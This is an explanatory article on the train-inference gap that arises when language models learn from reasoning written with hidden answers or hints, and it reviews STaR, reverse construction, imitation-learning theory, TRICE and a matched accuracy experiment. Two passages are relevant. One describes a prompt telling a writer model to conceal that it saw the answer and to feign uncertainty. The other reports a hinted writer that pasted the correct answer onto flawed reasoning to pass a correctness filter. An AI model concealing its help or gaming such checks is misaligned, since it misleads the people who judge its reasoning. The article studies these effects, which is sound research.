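# Training language models on reasoning written with hidden guidance: the train-inference gap and its remedies

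## Background: training a model on reasoning that was written with help

Developers often teach language models to reason by training them to imitate worked solutions. The person or model writing a solution has often seen something that the trained model will never see in use, such as the correct answer, a reference solution or a hidden fact about the task. Researchers call this privileged information, or guidance. It creates a mismatch, the train-inference gap, because the writer knew what conclusion the reasoning had to reach and the model will not. The practice is common in training for mathematics, code, question answering and tool use. Checking whether the final answer is right, the usual quality check, does not detect the mismatch.

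### Next-token prediction and imitation

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Qwen3, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes how the model samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

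Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with target texts and adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A target token adds about 0.1 to this sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gives it 0.01, so training puts the most weight on tokens the model did not expect. The formula has no term for whether a token is true or for what the writer knew when choosing it. In agent training, where the text alternates between a model's actions and an environment's replies, developers usually restrict the sum to the tokens the model must produce. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to reason with the help of a logic solver, keeps the solver's replies in the context but excludes them from the loss.

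The target texts here are trajectories, which are written sequences of reasoning steps that lead to an answer. An agent's trajectory also includes actions.

> How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?

The answer is 33. An answer-blind solution, one that the writer composes from the question alone, might run:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. Adding them double-counts the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. Those could be the multiples of 24. But 12 is divisible by both, so they are the multiples of 12, of which there are 8. The answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

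In another attempt, just as fluent, the model uses the multiples of 24, counts four of them and gets 37. This is a plausible error, a wrong step that is likely under the model and reads like good reasoning.

The standard way to build a training set from such attempts is to sample trajectories, keep those that reach the correct final answer, and fine-tune on them, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. The middle step, the correctness filter, checks only the final answer, so it would keep the solution ending in 33 and discard the one ending in 37.

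### Why the writer gets help

Sampling and filtering requires at least one successful attempt per problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts will all fail more than 99% of the time, and the problem will add nothing to the training set. The training set therefore loses the hard problems, from which the model had the most to learn.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit in *STaR*, where they trained a model repeatedly on its own correct solutions. The model stopped improving once it stopped solving new problems. They also tried raising the sampling temperature to get more varied samples, but this made things worse. More samples reached the right answer through wrong reasoning and still passed the filter, and in arithmetic the working that the model learned to write became nonsense.

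Verified question-answer pairs are plentiful, but step-by-step derivations for them are scarce. The makers of proprietary models often withhold the reasoning behind an agent's actions, and records of people browsing the web or committing code never contained any. In *CoT-Factory*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model can supply the missing reasoning without seeing the recorded action. They had an open model generate reasoning and an action from the recorded history, and kept a sample only if its action matched the recorded one. The first attempt succeeded at 40.74% of steps, and after eight attempts 26.27% of steps still had no reasoning. Showing the model the recorded action removes the need to find it by repeated sampling.

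### The main recipes

The best-known early recipe is STaR itself, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman and colleagues applied it to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in a loop:

1. The current model attempts every problem in the training set, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. The correctness filter keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For the problems it failed, the model writes a new solution with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The inventors of the method called this step rationalization.
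4. The filter keeps the new solutions that end in the marked answer, and the hint is deleted from their prompts, as if the model had reasoned without it.
5. Fine-tuning starts afresh from the original pretrained model, on both sets together, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

For the counting problem, step 3 could yield an answer-conditioned solution like this:

> There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. The answer is 33, so this sum counts 8 numbers twice, namely the multiples of both 4 and 6. The answer is 41 − 8 = 33.

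Every sentence in the reasoning is true, and the filter keeps it. But the 8 came from subtracting 33 from 41, which a student without the 33 cannot do. The student would need to work out that the shared multiples are the multiples of 12, and the text doesn't include that step.

The reported effect of rationalisation was uneven. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, Zelikman and colleagues reached 72.5% accuracy with it and 68.8% without, against 60.0% for a model fine-tuned to give the answer directly. Rationalisation raised the share of training problems with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.7% with rationalisation and 10.1% without, and rationalised solutions accounted for only 0.5% of the training problems. Rationalisation helped most visibly in addition, where one round of training raised accuracy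 on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another.

These comparisons add hinted solutions only for problems that had no blind solution. They show that for a weak model a hinted solution can be better than none, but not whether it is as good as a blind one. When Lee and colleagues later replaced blind solutions with hinted ones for the same problems, accuracy fell. The filter is also lenient on CommonsenseQA, where a guess is right one time in five. For example, when asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, the model reached the correct answer, "tree", by reasoning that squirrels are not small dogs.

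In reverse construction, the writer always receives the question with its finished answer and composes the reasoning that connects them, whereas STaR supplies the answer only when attempts without it fail. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such data from 100,000 user queries, using one large model to write the answers and another to write the reasoning. Many of these answers are whole responses with no single value to match, so an ordinary correctness filter is of little use. In the paper's notation, the student trains on reasoning drawn from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, the distribution of reasoning $R$ given question $Q$ and answer $A$, but must then reason from the question alone, under $P(R \mid Q)$.

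Some prompts instruct the writer to hide that it had help. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev et al., 2026) gives a model the correct option of a multiple-choice question and forbids any sign that the answer was available. The prompt asks for reasoning that reads as if the model were solving the question from scratch, "including any natural uncertainty, consideration of multiple options ...", so hesitation in the text is there because the prompt asked for it.

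Zhu and colleagues applied reverse construction to agents. Their writer model is given the task, the history up to a given step and the recorded action, but nothing that happened afterwards. To train it, they took pairs in which an open model had produced reasoning and then an action, and reversed them so that the action became input and the reasoning became the target. Their filter is much stricter than a check on the outcome. A second model extracts each problem and plan stated in the reasoning and checks it against the history. If no candidate passes in eight tries, the action stays in the data but the reasoning is excluded from the loss. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting data solved 26.96% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. This was 8.61 percentage points more than before training and close to the 28.46% achieved with the original reasoning.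 When an earlier method of the same family was given the same number of tries, its student scored below the untrained model on every benchmark. These results suggest that guided writing can produce useful training text, but that much depends on how the writer is trained and what the filter checks.

A third recipe starts from a failed attempt. In the experiments of Goncharov and colleagues, the writer sees the question, the faulty reasoning, the wrong option it reached and the right one, and continues the text as though the same reasoner had noticed a mistake midway. Correct attempts stay unchanged. For the counting problem, the writer would continue the attempt that stopped at the multiples of 24 by noting that 12 is divisible by both numbers, and end at 33. The training text contains the error and its correction, but omits the notice to the writer that a correction was needed. Under the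 plain SFT loss, the mistaken opening is also target text, so training makes it more likely too.

In agent tasks, the guidance is often a hidden state of the environment. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, let a teacher model see where the objects in a simulated household are, which product a shopper wants, or the reference code for a programming task. The teacher rewrites the student's steps in failed runs, with instructions not to reveal this information, and the student trains on the corrections without the hidden state. Guidance can also be more limited. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives three kinds of help from a stronger agent's runs: the full tool calls, the tool calls without their arguments, and a short hint in which the student model summarises a successful run. In *OpenSeeker* (2026), a project on web-search agents,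 the writer sees a summary of each earlier search result, while the student trains on the raw page. With effort, the student could extract everything in that summary from its own input, unlike the location of a mug in a closed cupboard.

### Where the guidance sits

In all these recipes, developers give the guidance only to the writer and delete it before training. The student's prompt is therefore the same in training as in use, and any problem is in the target text. The alternative is to put guidance in the student's prompt during training and remove it later. *AHEAD* (2026) gives an example from agent training, in which developers supply written descriptions of skills while the agent learns and remove them at test time. It traces the idea to a line of work from 2019 known as learning by cheating.

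With this second placement, the target may suit the training prompt perfectly but cause problems when the prompt changes. Zelikman and colleagues found a small example. They left the hints in some of the training prompts to stop their model from losing its ability to rationalise, and the model appeared to learn that the final answer always equals the hinted one. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it reasoned that people wait for flights at airports but then answered "train station", the option already marked in the prompt, regardless of its reasoning.

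### Learning using privileged information

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced this idea for classifiers in 2009, calling it learning using privileged information. To the usual training pair $(x, y)$ of input and label, they added a teacher's explanation $x^\star$, which is missing at test time. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy, where $x$ is the image, $x^\star$ is an oncologist's written report on it, and $y$ is whether the tissue is cancerous. The explanation was meant to speed up learning. If good explanations make the error shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, a thousand examples can reduce the error as much as a million would without explanations.

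Lopez-Paz and colleagues merged this idea with distillation, in which a small model imitates the graded predictions of a large one. Their procedure has three steps. Train a teacher to predict $y$ from $x^\star$. Record its predicted probabilities $s_i$ for every training example. Then train a student $f_s$, which sees only $x$, to minimise the average of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y_i, f_s(x_i)) + \lambda\,\ell(s_i, f_s(x_i)),$$

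where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the student follows the teacher instead of the true label. Even here guidance does not always pay. *PG-SFT* (2026), looking back over this literature, points to findings that stronger privileged features need not produce a better student.

The biopsy and the counting problem differ in what the student has to reproduce, and this difference matters for all later work built on the idea. In the biopsy case, the teacher gives the student a probability that the tissue is cancerous, and the student never has to reproduce the oncologist's report. A student trained on guided reasoning has to reproduce a long text token by token, and any sentence in that text may depend on information that only the writer could see, as the 8 in the answer-conditioned solution does.

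### How the gap differs from exposure bias

Imitation has another well-known mismatch. During SFT a model learns to continue prefixes that someone else wrote, but in use it must continue its own. Once its text departs from the kind it trained on, it drifts further. Robert and Qader call this by its usual name, exposure bias. Exposure bias concerns the text already written, $y_{<t}$, whereas the train-inference gap concerns information that shaped the text but never appeared in it.

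Exposure bias and the gap caused by hidden guidance can each occur without the other. A student that copies solutions a stronger model wrote without seeing the answer suffers from exposure bias, even though neither model had guidance. A teacher that knows the answer can score text the student wrote, which removes exposure bias but keeps the gap.

A theorem by Choudhury and Sodhi puts the two problems in separate terms. Their method runs for $N$ rounds, and in each round the privileged teacher $\pi^E$ corrects histories that the student itself has produced. At least one of the resulting policies $\pi$ then falls short of the teacher by no more than a fixed multiple of two terms:

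$$\bar{J}(\pi^E) - \bar{J}(\pi) \;\le\; H\,\bigl(\epsilon + \gamma(N)\bigr).$$

Here $\bar{J}$ is a policy's average performance over the steps of a task, and $H$ is a coefficient for how recoverable mistakes are. The term $\gamma(N)$ is the average regret of the training updates, roughly how far they still fall short of the best policy in hindsight. It shrinks with more rounds of training on the student's own histories, the standard treatment for exposure bias. The term $\epsilon$, the realizability gap, is the average distance between what the teacher does when it can see the hidden state and what the best policy can do from the observable history alone. It does not depend on $N$, so further rounds with the same teacher do not reduce it.

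## What a student learns when the guidance is deleted

### The teacher's average

Suppose a teacher writes training text with guidance $z$ in view, and a developer deletes $z$ before training. Let $q(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$ be the teacher's probability for the next token. The student sees only the prompt $x$ and the text so far, so it must use one distribution $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for every value that $z$ might have had. In a very large training set, the same beginning occurs with many values of $z$, and the SFT loss at that point averages to

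$$-\sum_z P(z \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_v q(v \mid x, z, y_{<t})\, \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Since $p$ does not depend on $z$, the sum over $z$ affects only $q$. The loss is therefore the cross-entropy between $p$ and an averaged teacher,

$$\bar q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_z P(z \mid x, y_{<t})\, q(v \mid x, z, y_{<t}),$$

and it is lowest when $p = \bar q$. The best possible student gives each token the teacher's probability averaged over everything the teacher might have known, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the prompt and the text so far. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved this for agents that imitate an expert with hidden inputs. They called the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap, and Robert and Qader note that work from 2026 found the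 same gap in language models.

For example, let $z$ be A or B with equal probability, and let the teacher write a token with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The student learns to write that token with probability 0.5, which doesn't match the teacher's probability under either A or B.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student remains from the teacher. It is the extra loss from predicting with $p$ when the text comes from $q$. Averaged over $z$, it splits into two parts:

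$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + I(Y_t; Z \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training can reduce the term $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$ to zero. The other term is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the guidance, which measures how much knowing $z$ would help predict that token. It does not contain $p$, so training cannot lower it. In the example it is 0.37 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The SFT loss is higher still because it also includes the teacher's own randomness.

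*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) derive the same floor for language models that learn from a guided copy of themselves. Yang and colleagues also argue that the floor destabilises training. Hossain and colleagues add that the averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average, so imitating the teacher can make a student less decisive.

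The floors at each token of a text written by the teacher add up to $I(Y; Z \mid X)$, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about $z$. If the teacher knew which of four options was right, the total is at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats, however long the solution is. A 300-token solution with an average loss of 0.3 nats per token has a total loss of 90 nats, so a developer would hardly notice the floor in a training curve. If the guidance is the same for every problem, there is no uncertainty about $z$ and the floor is zero.

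### Poisoned Doors

The average is the best prediction of what the teacher will do, but it can be a bad way to act. Weihs and colleagues show this with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version they tested, an agent faces four doors:

- Door 1 has a fixed ten-digit code, with each digit 0, 1 or 2. Opening it pays 1, and a wrong code pays 0.
- Doors 2, 3 and 4 have no lock. One of them, chosen at random in each episode, pays 2, and each of the other two pays −2.

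An agent that cannot tell the unlocked doors apart does best to learn the code and take the 1. An expert that knows the good door opens it at once and earns 2. A student that imitates this expert sees doors 2, 3 and 4 opened equally often, so it opens each with probability 1/3 and earns on average

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With $N$ doors the student's average is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches −2 as $N$ grows. The student never tries door 1, because the expert never did. Its training loss is exactly at the floor, here $\ln 3$ or about 1.1 nats, so by that measure it has learned perfectly.

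In the experiments of Weihs and colleagues, imitation earned a reward of −0.59, pure reinforcement learning 0, and combinations of the two −0.17. Starting from imitation made reinforcement learning harder, because it had to undo the learned habit and then find the one correct code out of 59,049 by chance. Their method, ADVISOR, earned the full reward of 1. It imitates the expert in states where a student could reproduce the expert's choice, and learns from reward elsewhere.

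Guided demonstrations can also omit the step of gathering information. In another task used to test ADVISOR, an agent must cross a grid with rivers of lava, and the grid stays dark until the agent uses a light switch. The expert knows the map and walks the shortest path in the dark, so its demonstrations never include the switch. Imitation scored 0.88 out of 1 in the ordinary version of this task and 0 in the dark version, where ADVISOR scored 0.80. A solution written with the answer in view can likewise skip the search for a method.

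Hidden information does not always do damage. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a model that learns to drive from drone footage. The human driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage does not show. In the paper's simplified version, the driver always earns 1 and the imitator averages 0.5. Imitation would work if the tail light influenced the driver's action but had no bearing on the outcome. Under the paper's general criterion, which applies when only the causal diagram is known, a learner can match the expert's results if and only if its inputs include variables that block every hidden common cause of the expert's action and the outcome. By the same reasoning, guidance that changes only the wording of a solution raises the floor but need not reduce accuracy, so the size of the floor is a poor measure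 of the harm.

### The student's guesses as evidence

The weights $P(z \mid x, y_{<t})$ cause a separate problem. During training, a writer with access to $z$ produced the text so far, so that text is evidence about $z$. In use, the student produces the text without access to $z$, but still weights the possible values of $z$ as if an informed writer had produced it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

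In their smallest example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model fitted to records of this expert's choices learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it is right half the time, yet it predicts the prize with certainty.

The correction is to ignore the model's own actions when inferring $z$ and to use only what came back from outside. For actions $a_i$ and the environment's replies $o_i$, the two ways of inferring $z$ are

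$$P_{\text{train}}(z \mid \text{history}) \propto P(z)\prod_i \pi^E(a_i \mid z)\,P(o_i \mid z, a_i), \qquad P_{\text{use}}(z \mid \text{history}) \propto P(z)\prod_i P(o_i \mid z, a_i),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. In the language of causal inference, the model must treat its own actions as interventions.

A slot machine with five arms shows how strong the delusion can be. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with 0.1. Suppose the student pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so the student multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6. The loss is three times as likely if that other arm is the best, so the student then divides the odds by 3. The odds have doubled, when the loss should have cut them to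 a third.

Ortega and colleagues ran both versions for 20 rounds, three times each. By the last five rounds, all three corrected players were mostly pulling the best arm. In one run the deluded player pulled a bad arm 19 times and won 5 times, and in another it settled on a different bad arm. Researchers had already seen this habit of repeating an action in driving systems trained by imitation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, cite reports of cars that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command, and call the effect latching.

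Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models, for which every generated word is an action. In the hinted solution to the counting problem, the writer states the 8 and moves on without checking it, because the hint made a check unnecessary. A student trained on such solutions may guess 4 at this point, and will then also continue without checking.

How much harm this does depends on where the evidence about $z$ comes from. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) expect a large delusion when the expert acts predictably and the environment's feedback is noisy, and a small one when the feedback soon reveals $z$. Mathematical reasoning without tools is at the unfavourable extreme because the model gets no outside feedback.

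### Asking the expert about the student's own states

One remedy is to let the student act and ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the student reached, as Choudhury and Sodhi did with their teacher. The algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation) does this and trains on all the expert's replies collected so far. The student now produces the history without knowing $z$, so its actions carry no information about $z$. It still learns an average over $z$, but with the weights $P_{\text{use}}$, which are correct for its own texts.

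DAgger was designed to counter exposure bias, and it helps less the more accurately the student can predict the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that hidden guidance is a different problem, because without queries to the expert, the wrong weights remain however large the model and dataset are.

Recorded demonstrations cannot easily replace the queries. If the student picks an action other than the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have followed. Another recording may begin with the student's action, but its expert may have known a different $z$. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings can suffice in principle, given infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length in which $z$ stays fixed and every situation recurs. Their practical method instead lets the student explore and trains a second model to infer $z$ from what happens. *Causal Imitation Learning under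 Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows the hidden information to change during an episode. The target is again the expert's average action given the history.

Queries correct the weights, but the floor remains until the history reveals $z$. Swamy and colleagues show that a long history is enough if the replies depend on $z$ and the student can recover from early mistakes. Under these conditions, a student trained on its own histories approaches the expert's average performance, while one trained on recordings can do arbitrarily badly. In their five-arm experiments, students trained on recordings sometimes chose the right arm only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps, and a slight change in the noise could determine whether they succeeded. In continuous control tasks, access to history made such students perform worse.

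A household robot can meet these conditions by opening cupboards until it finds the mug. In Poisoned Doors, the first unlocked door ends the episode, so the student has no later step in which to use what it learned. Weihs and colleagues tried several imitation methods there, including DAgger.

Even with correct weights, the student may learn nothing useful. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the student writes a string of $T$ bits and succeeds only if all of them are equal. The untrained student picks bits at random and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or once in 512 attempts for ten bits. A teacher looks at the last bit of the student's finished string and recommends that bit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself using this hint, it would always succeed. But the student's earlier bits are unrelated to its last one, so the recommendation at each position averages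 50:50, which matches what the student already does, and training changes nothing.

Plain SFT on the teacher's own strings would have worked in this task. Those strings are all zeros or all ones, so a student could learn from them to repeat its first bit. The student would treat its own guess as evidence, but here any first guess is fine as long as the student sticks to it.

### When the question already fixes the answer

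So far $z$ has been something that the student's input $x$ does not determine, such as the location of a mug. When $z$ is the answer to a mathematics problem, $x$ determines it, so the mutual information is zero and the floor disappears. An unlimited reasoner could work out the answer first and then write exactly what the guided teacher would write.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the guidance as uncertain, because the student can neither see it nor derive it from the question. For a reference solution, this is partly right even in the strict sense, since a problem usually has several valid solutions and the question does not reveal which one the teacher saw. For a bare answer, the uncertainty comes from the student's limited ability to work it out. Mutual information does not reflect that difficulty, because it depends only on the joint distribution of questions and answers.

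What remains in this case is a gap in computation. The averaging result assumes that the student can represent any distribution whatever. A real student can reach only some set $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors, and its best result obeys

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, p)\big] \;\ge\; I(Y_t; Z \mid X, Y_{<t}).$$

The left side can be large even when the right side is zero. Take a training set in which each question gives the product of two 500-digit primes and each solution states only the factors. The product determines the factors completely, but no feasible amount of training will teach a student to write them down immediately. The student will learn that such answers are long odd numbers of about the right size. Given a new product, it will write a fluent but wrong answer, much as if the factors had been drawn at random.

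This kind of gap depends on the student model and on how much working the text shows. In the counting problem, a small model can produce each step of the answer-blind solution, but the hinted solution requires it to produce the 8 in a single step. A stronger model might be able to do that.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much seeing a reference solution helps models of different sizes. They cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems partway and had each model continue, with or without the solution in its prompt.

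| Continuations of failed attempts that reach the right answer | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37% | 50% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Full reference solution | 77% | 67% |

The full solution's advantage was 40 percentage points for the smaller model and 17 for the larger one. A difference in what the models can compute would explain this change, but missing information cannot, because each question had the same fixed answer for both models. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since each model continued from its own failed attempts. On attempts that had already ended correctly, the reference solution made little difference, and the smaller model recovered the answer in 99% of cases with it and 95% without it.

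Training can fail for reasons other than limited capacity. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, tested a task that has an easy solution and no hidden guidance. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists all the connections, so the model could trace the path back from the goal and then write it in reverse. But during training it is given the correct path so far at every step. After the first step, it can predict each point without using the goal, by looking up the only connection that leads on from the previous point. Both architectures they tested failed to learn which path to take at the start, the one difficult choice in the task.

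*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) attributes this to too little training signal at the early decision, because later tokens are so easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that, in some settings, a model could solve the task when trained to predict several tokens at once with the correct path hidden. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently.

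A guided solution can contain a single token that the student has to guess, at the point where the writer used the answer, followed by tokens that are easy to predict. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1 in a 60-token solution, it adds 2.3 to the total loss but only 0.04 to the average loss per token. A developer could therefore see a low training loss while the student is still guessing at the decisive step.

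### Filtered blind solutions compared with hinted ones

The alternative is to train on solutions that the model wrote without the answer and that passed the correctness filter. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, give a precise account of what separates these from hinted solutions. They treat the reasoning $r$ as an unobserved variable between the question $x$ and the answer $a$. The model's chance of answering correctly is then

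$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\, c(r, a),$$

where $c(r,a)$ is 1 if the reasoning ends in $a$ and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to change the weights to raise the logarithm of this chance is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta(r \mid x, a)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

This is an SFT step on reasoning drawn from $p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$, the model's own distribution of reasoning given that it reaches the right answer. Sampling solutions without showing the model the answer, then keeping those that pass, draws from exactly this distribution. A solution $r$ is sampled and passes with probability $p_\theta(r \mid x)\,c(r,a)$, and dividing by the overall pass rate gives $p_\theta(r \mid x, a)$ by Bayes' rule.

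Solutions written with the answer in the prompt come from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, a)$, even if the same model writes them and they all pass the filter. To correct for this, each hinted solution needs an importance weight proportional to $p_\theta(r \mid x)\,c(r,a) / q(r \mid x, a)$.

Suppose the model can reach 33 in the counting problem in only two ways. It can derive the multiples of 12, or it can state 33 and subtract, which requires a lucky guess if it hasn't been given the answer. Suppose also that 90% of its attempts without the hint are wrong, and that the hint makes it more likely to subtract.

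| | Derive the multiples of 12 | State 33 and subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a blind attempt | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Share of blind solutions that pass the filter | 80% | 20% |
| Share of hinted solutions | 10% | 90% |
| Importance weight | 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8 | 0.02 / 0.90 ≈ 0.022 |
| Share of hinted solutions after weighting | 80% | 20% |

Without weights, nine in ten hinted solutions teach the student to state an answer it will not have at inference. The weights restore the right proportions by counting each derivation 36 times as heavily as each subtraction, but 1,000 weighted solutions are then only about as useful as 155 unweighted ones. Blind sampling keeps lucky guesses at their natural share, so the filtered solutions follow the right distribution but are not all sound.

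Phan and colleagues got poor results from importance weights when they trained the hinted writer alongside the model. A solution's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and most ratios are slightly below 1. At a typical ratio of 0.98, a 100-token solution gets a weight of 0.13 and a 300-token solution gets 0.002. Short solutions therefore dominated, and in some runs the model ended up writing no reasoning.

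Careful tuning sometimes prevented this collapse, but then the hinted writer learned to reason just as the blind model did, mistakes included, and to paste in the correct answer at the end, which would get the text past the correctness filter. In one such run, the two differed by only 0.61 nats over the reasoning but by 42.5 nats over the final answer.

Their own method, TRICE, avoids the weights. It stores one solution per question, initially a hinted one. In each round the model makes a new blind attempt, which replaces the stored solution if it is correct, and the model trains on the stored solutions that are correct. A refined version also makes wrong attempts less likely. Phan and colleagues used it to tune a learned prompt for the model PaLM 2, and compared it on GSM8K with several alternatives:

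| Training method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% |
| Solutions written by people | 58.6% |
| TRICE, refined version | 74.7% |
| Blind sampling and filtering | 77.9% |

On a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks, TRICE scored 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for blind sampling and 62.0% for STaR. It is unclear how much the hints contributed to STaR's low scores, because STaR also trained for many steps on a single set of solutions and largely memorised them. The weak result for solutions written by people fits the theory better, because those solutions do not follow the model's own distribution either. Phan and colleagues suggest that the training loss may reward matching the style of human solutions more than their substance.

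TRICE can keep training the model on some of the hinted solutions it starts with. A stored solution lasts for $1/p_\theta(a \mid x)$ rounds on average before a correct blind attempt replaces it. A hinted solution is therefore soon replaced if the model solves the question once in ten attempts, but may remain for the entire run if the model solves it once in a thousand. These hard questions are the ones developers wanted hints for.

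## How much accuracy is lost when the writer was shown the answer

The theory predicts that hinted solutions will teach a student steps it cannot carry out, but not how much accuracy the student will lose as a result. Lee and colleagues measured this loss in an experiment that changes only the writer's prompt.

### The matched comparison

The writer was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. It attempted the same math problems under two prompts. The blind prompt contained only the problem, and the hinted prompt also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers sampled two solutions per problem under each prompt and kept the first that ended in the right answer. They used only the 935 problems that had such a solution under both prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind solutions and another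 on the hinted ones, with identical settings and only the problem in the training prompt.

| Test | Trained on blind solutions | Trained on hinted solutions | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school problems | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad level | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

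Each figure is the average of three training runs, and the accuracy loss on MATH-500 varied only between 15.6 and 16.6 points. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on that test before any training. Its accuracy stayed about the same after training on its own blind solutions and fell after training on the hinted ones.

Accuracy generally fell more on harder problems. On MATH-500, the loss was zero at the easiest of five levels, about 14 or 15 points at the next two, and about 20 at the hardest two. Minerva is an exception, since both students scored lower on it than on AIME but lost less accuracy.

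The hinted solutions were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so the student might have scored lower only because it was trained on less working. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind solution to the length of the matching hinted one, kept the correct answer, and trained another student. It scored 95.0%, which rules out length as the cause.

Training consisted of one pass over 935 solutions, or about 20 updates of 48 solutions each. The experiment shows how quickly hinted text can damage a strong model, but not what happens over a long training run with far more data.

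### Answers that come too early

Hinted solutions tend to state the answer near the start. For a solution $c$, let $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ be the point at which the correct answer first appears, as a fraction of the length of the reasoning. The answer-first rate of a set of solutions $C$ is the share in which this happens within the first fifth:

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(c) < 0.2].$$

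The rate was 47.4% for the hinted solutions and 26.6% for the blind ones. The blind rate is well above zero partly because some problems have answers that any solver can reach quickly.

The student trained on hinted solutions also learned to state its own final answer early. On MATH-500, where neither student saw an answer, it did so in 48.7% of cases, against 36.5% for the blind-trained student. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Part of the gap arises because the hinted student wrote longer texts, so the first fifth of each text had more room for an answer. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

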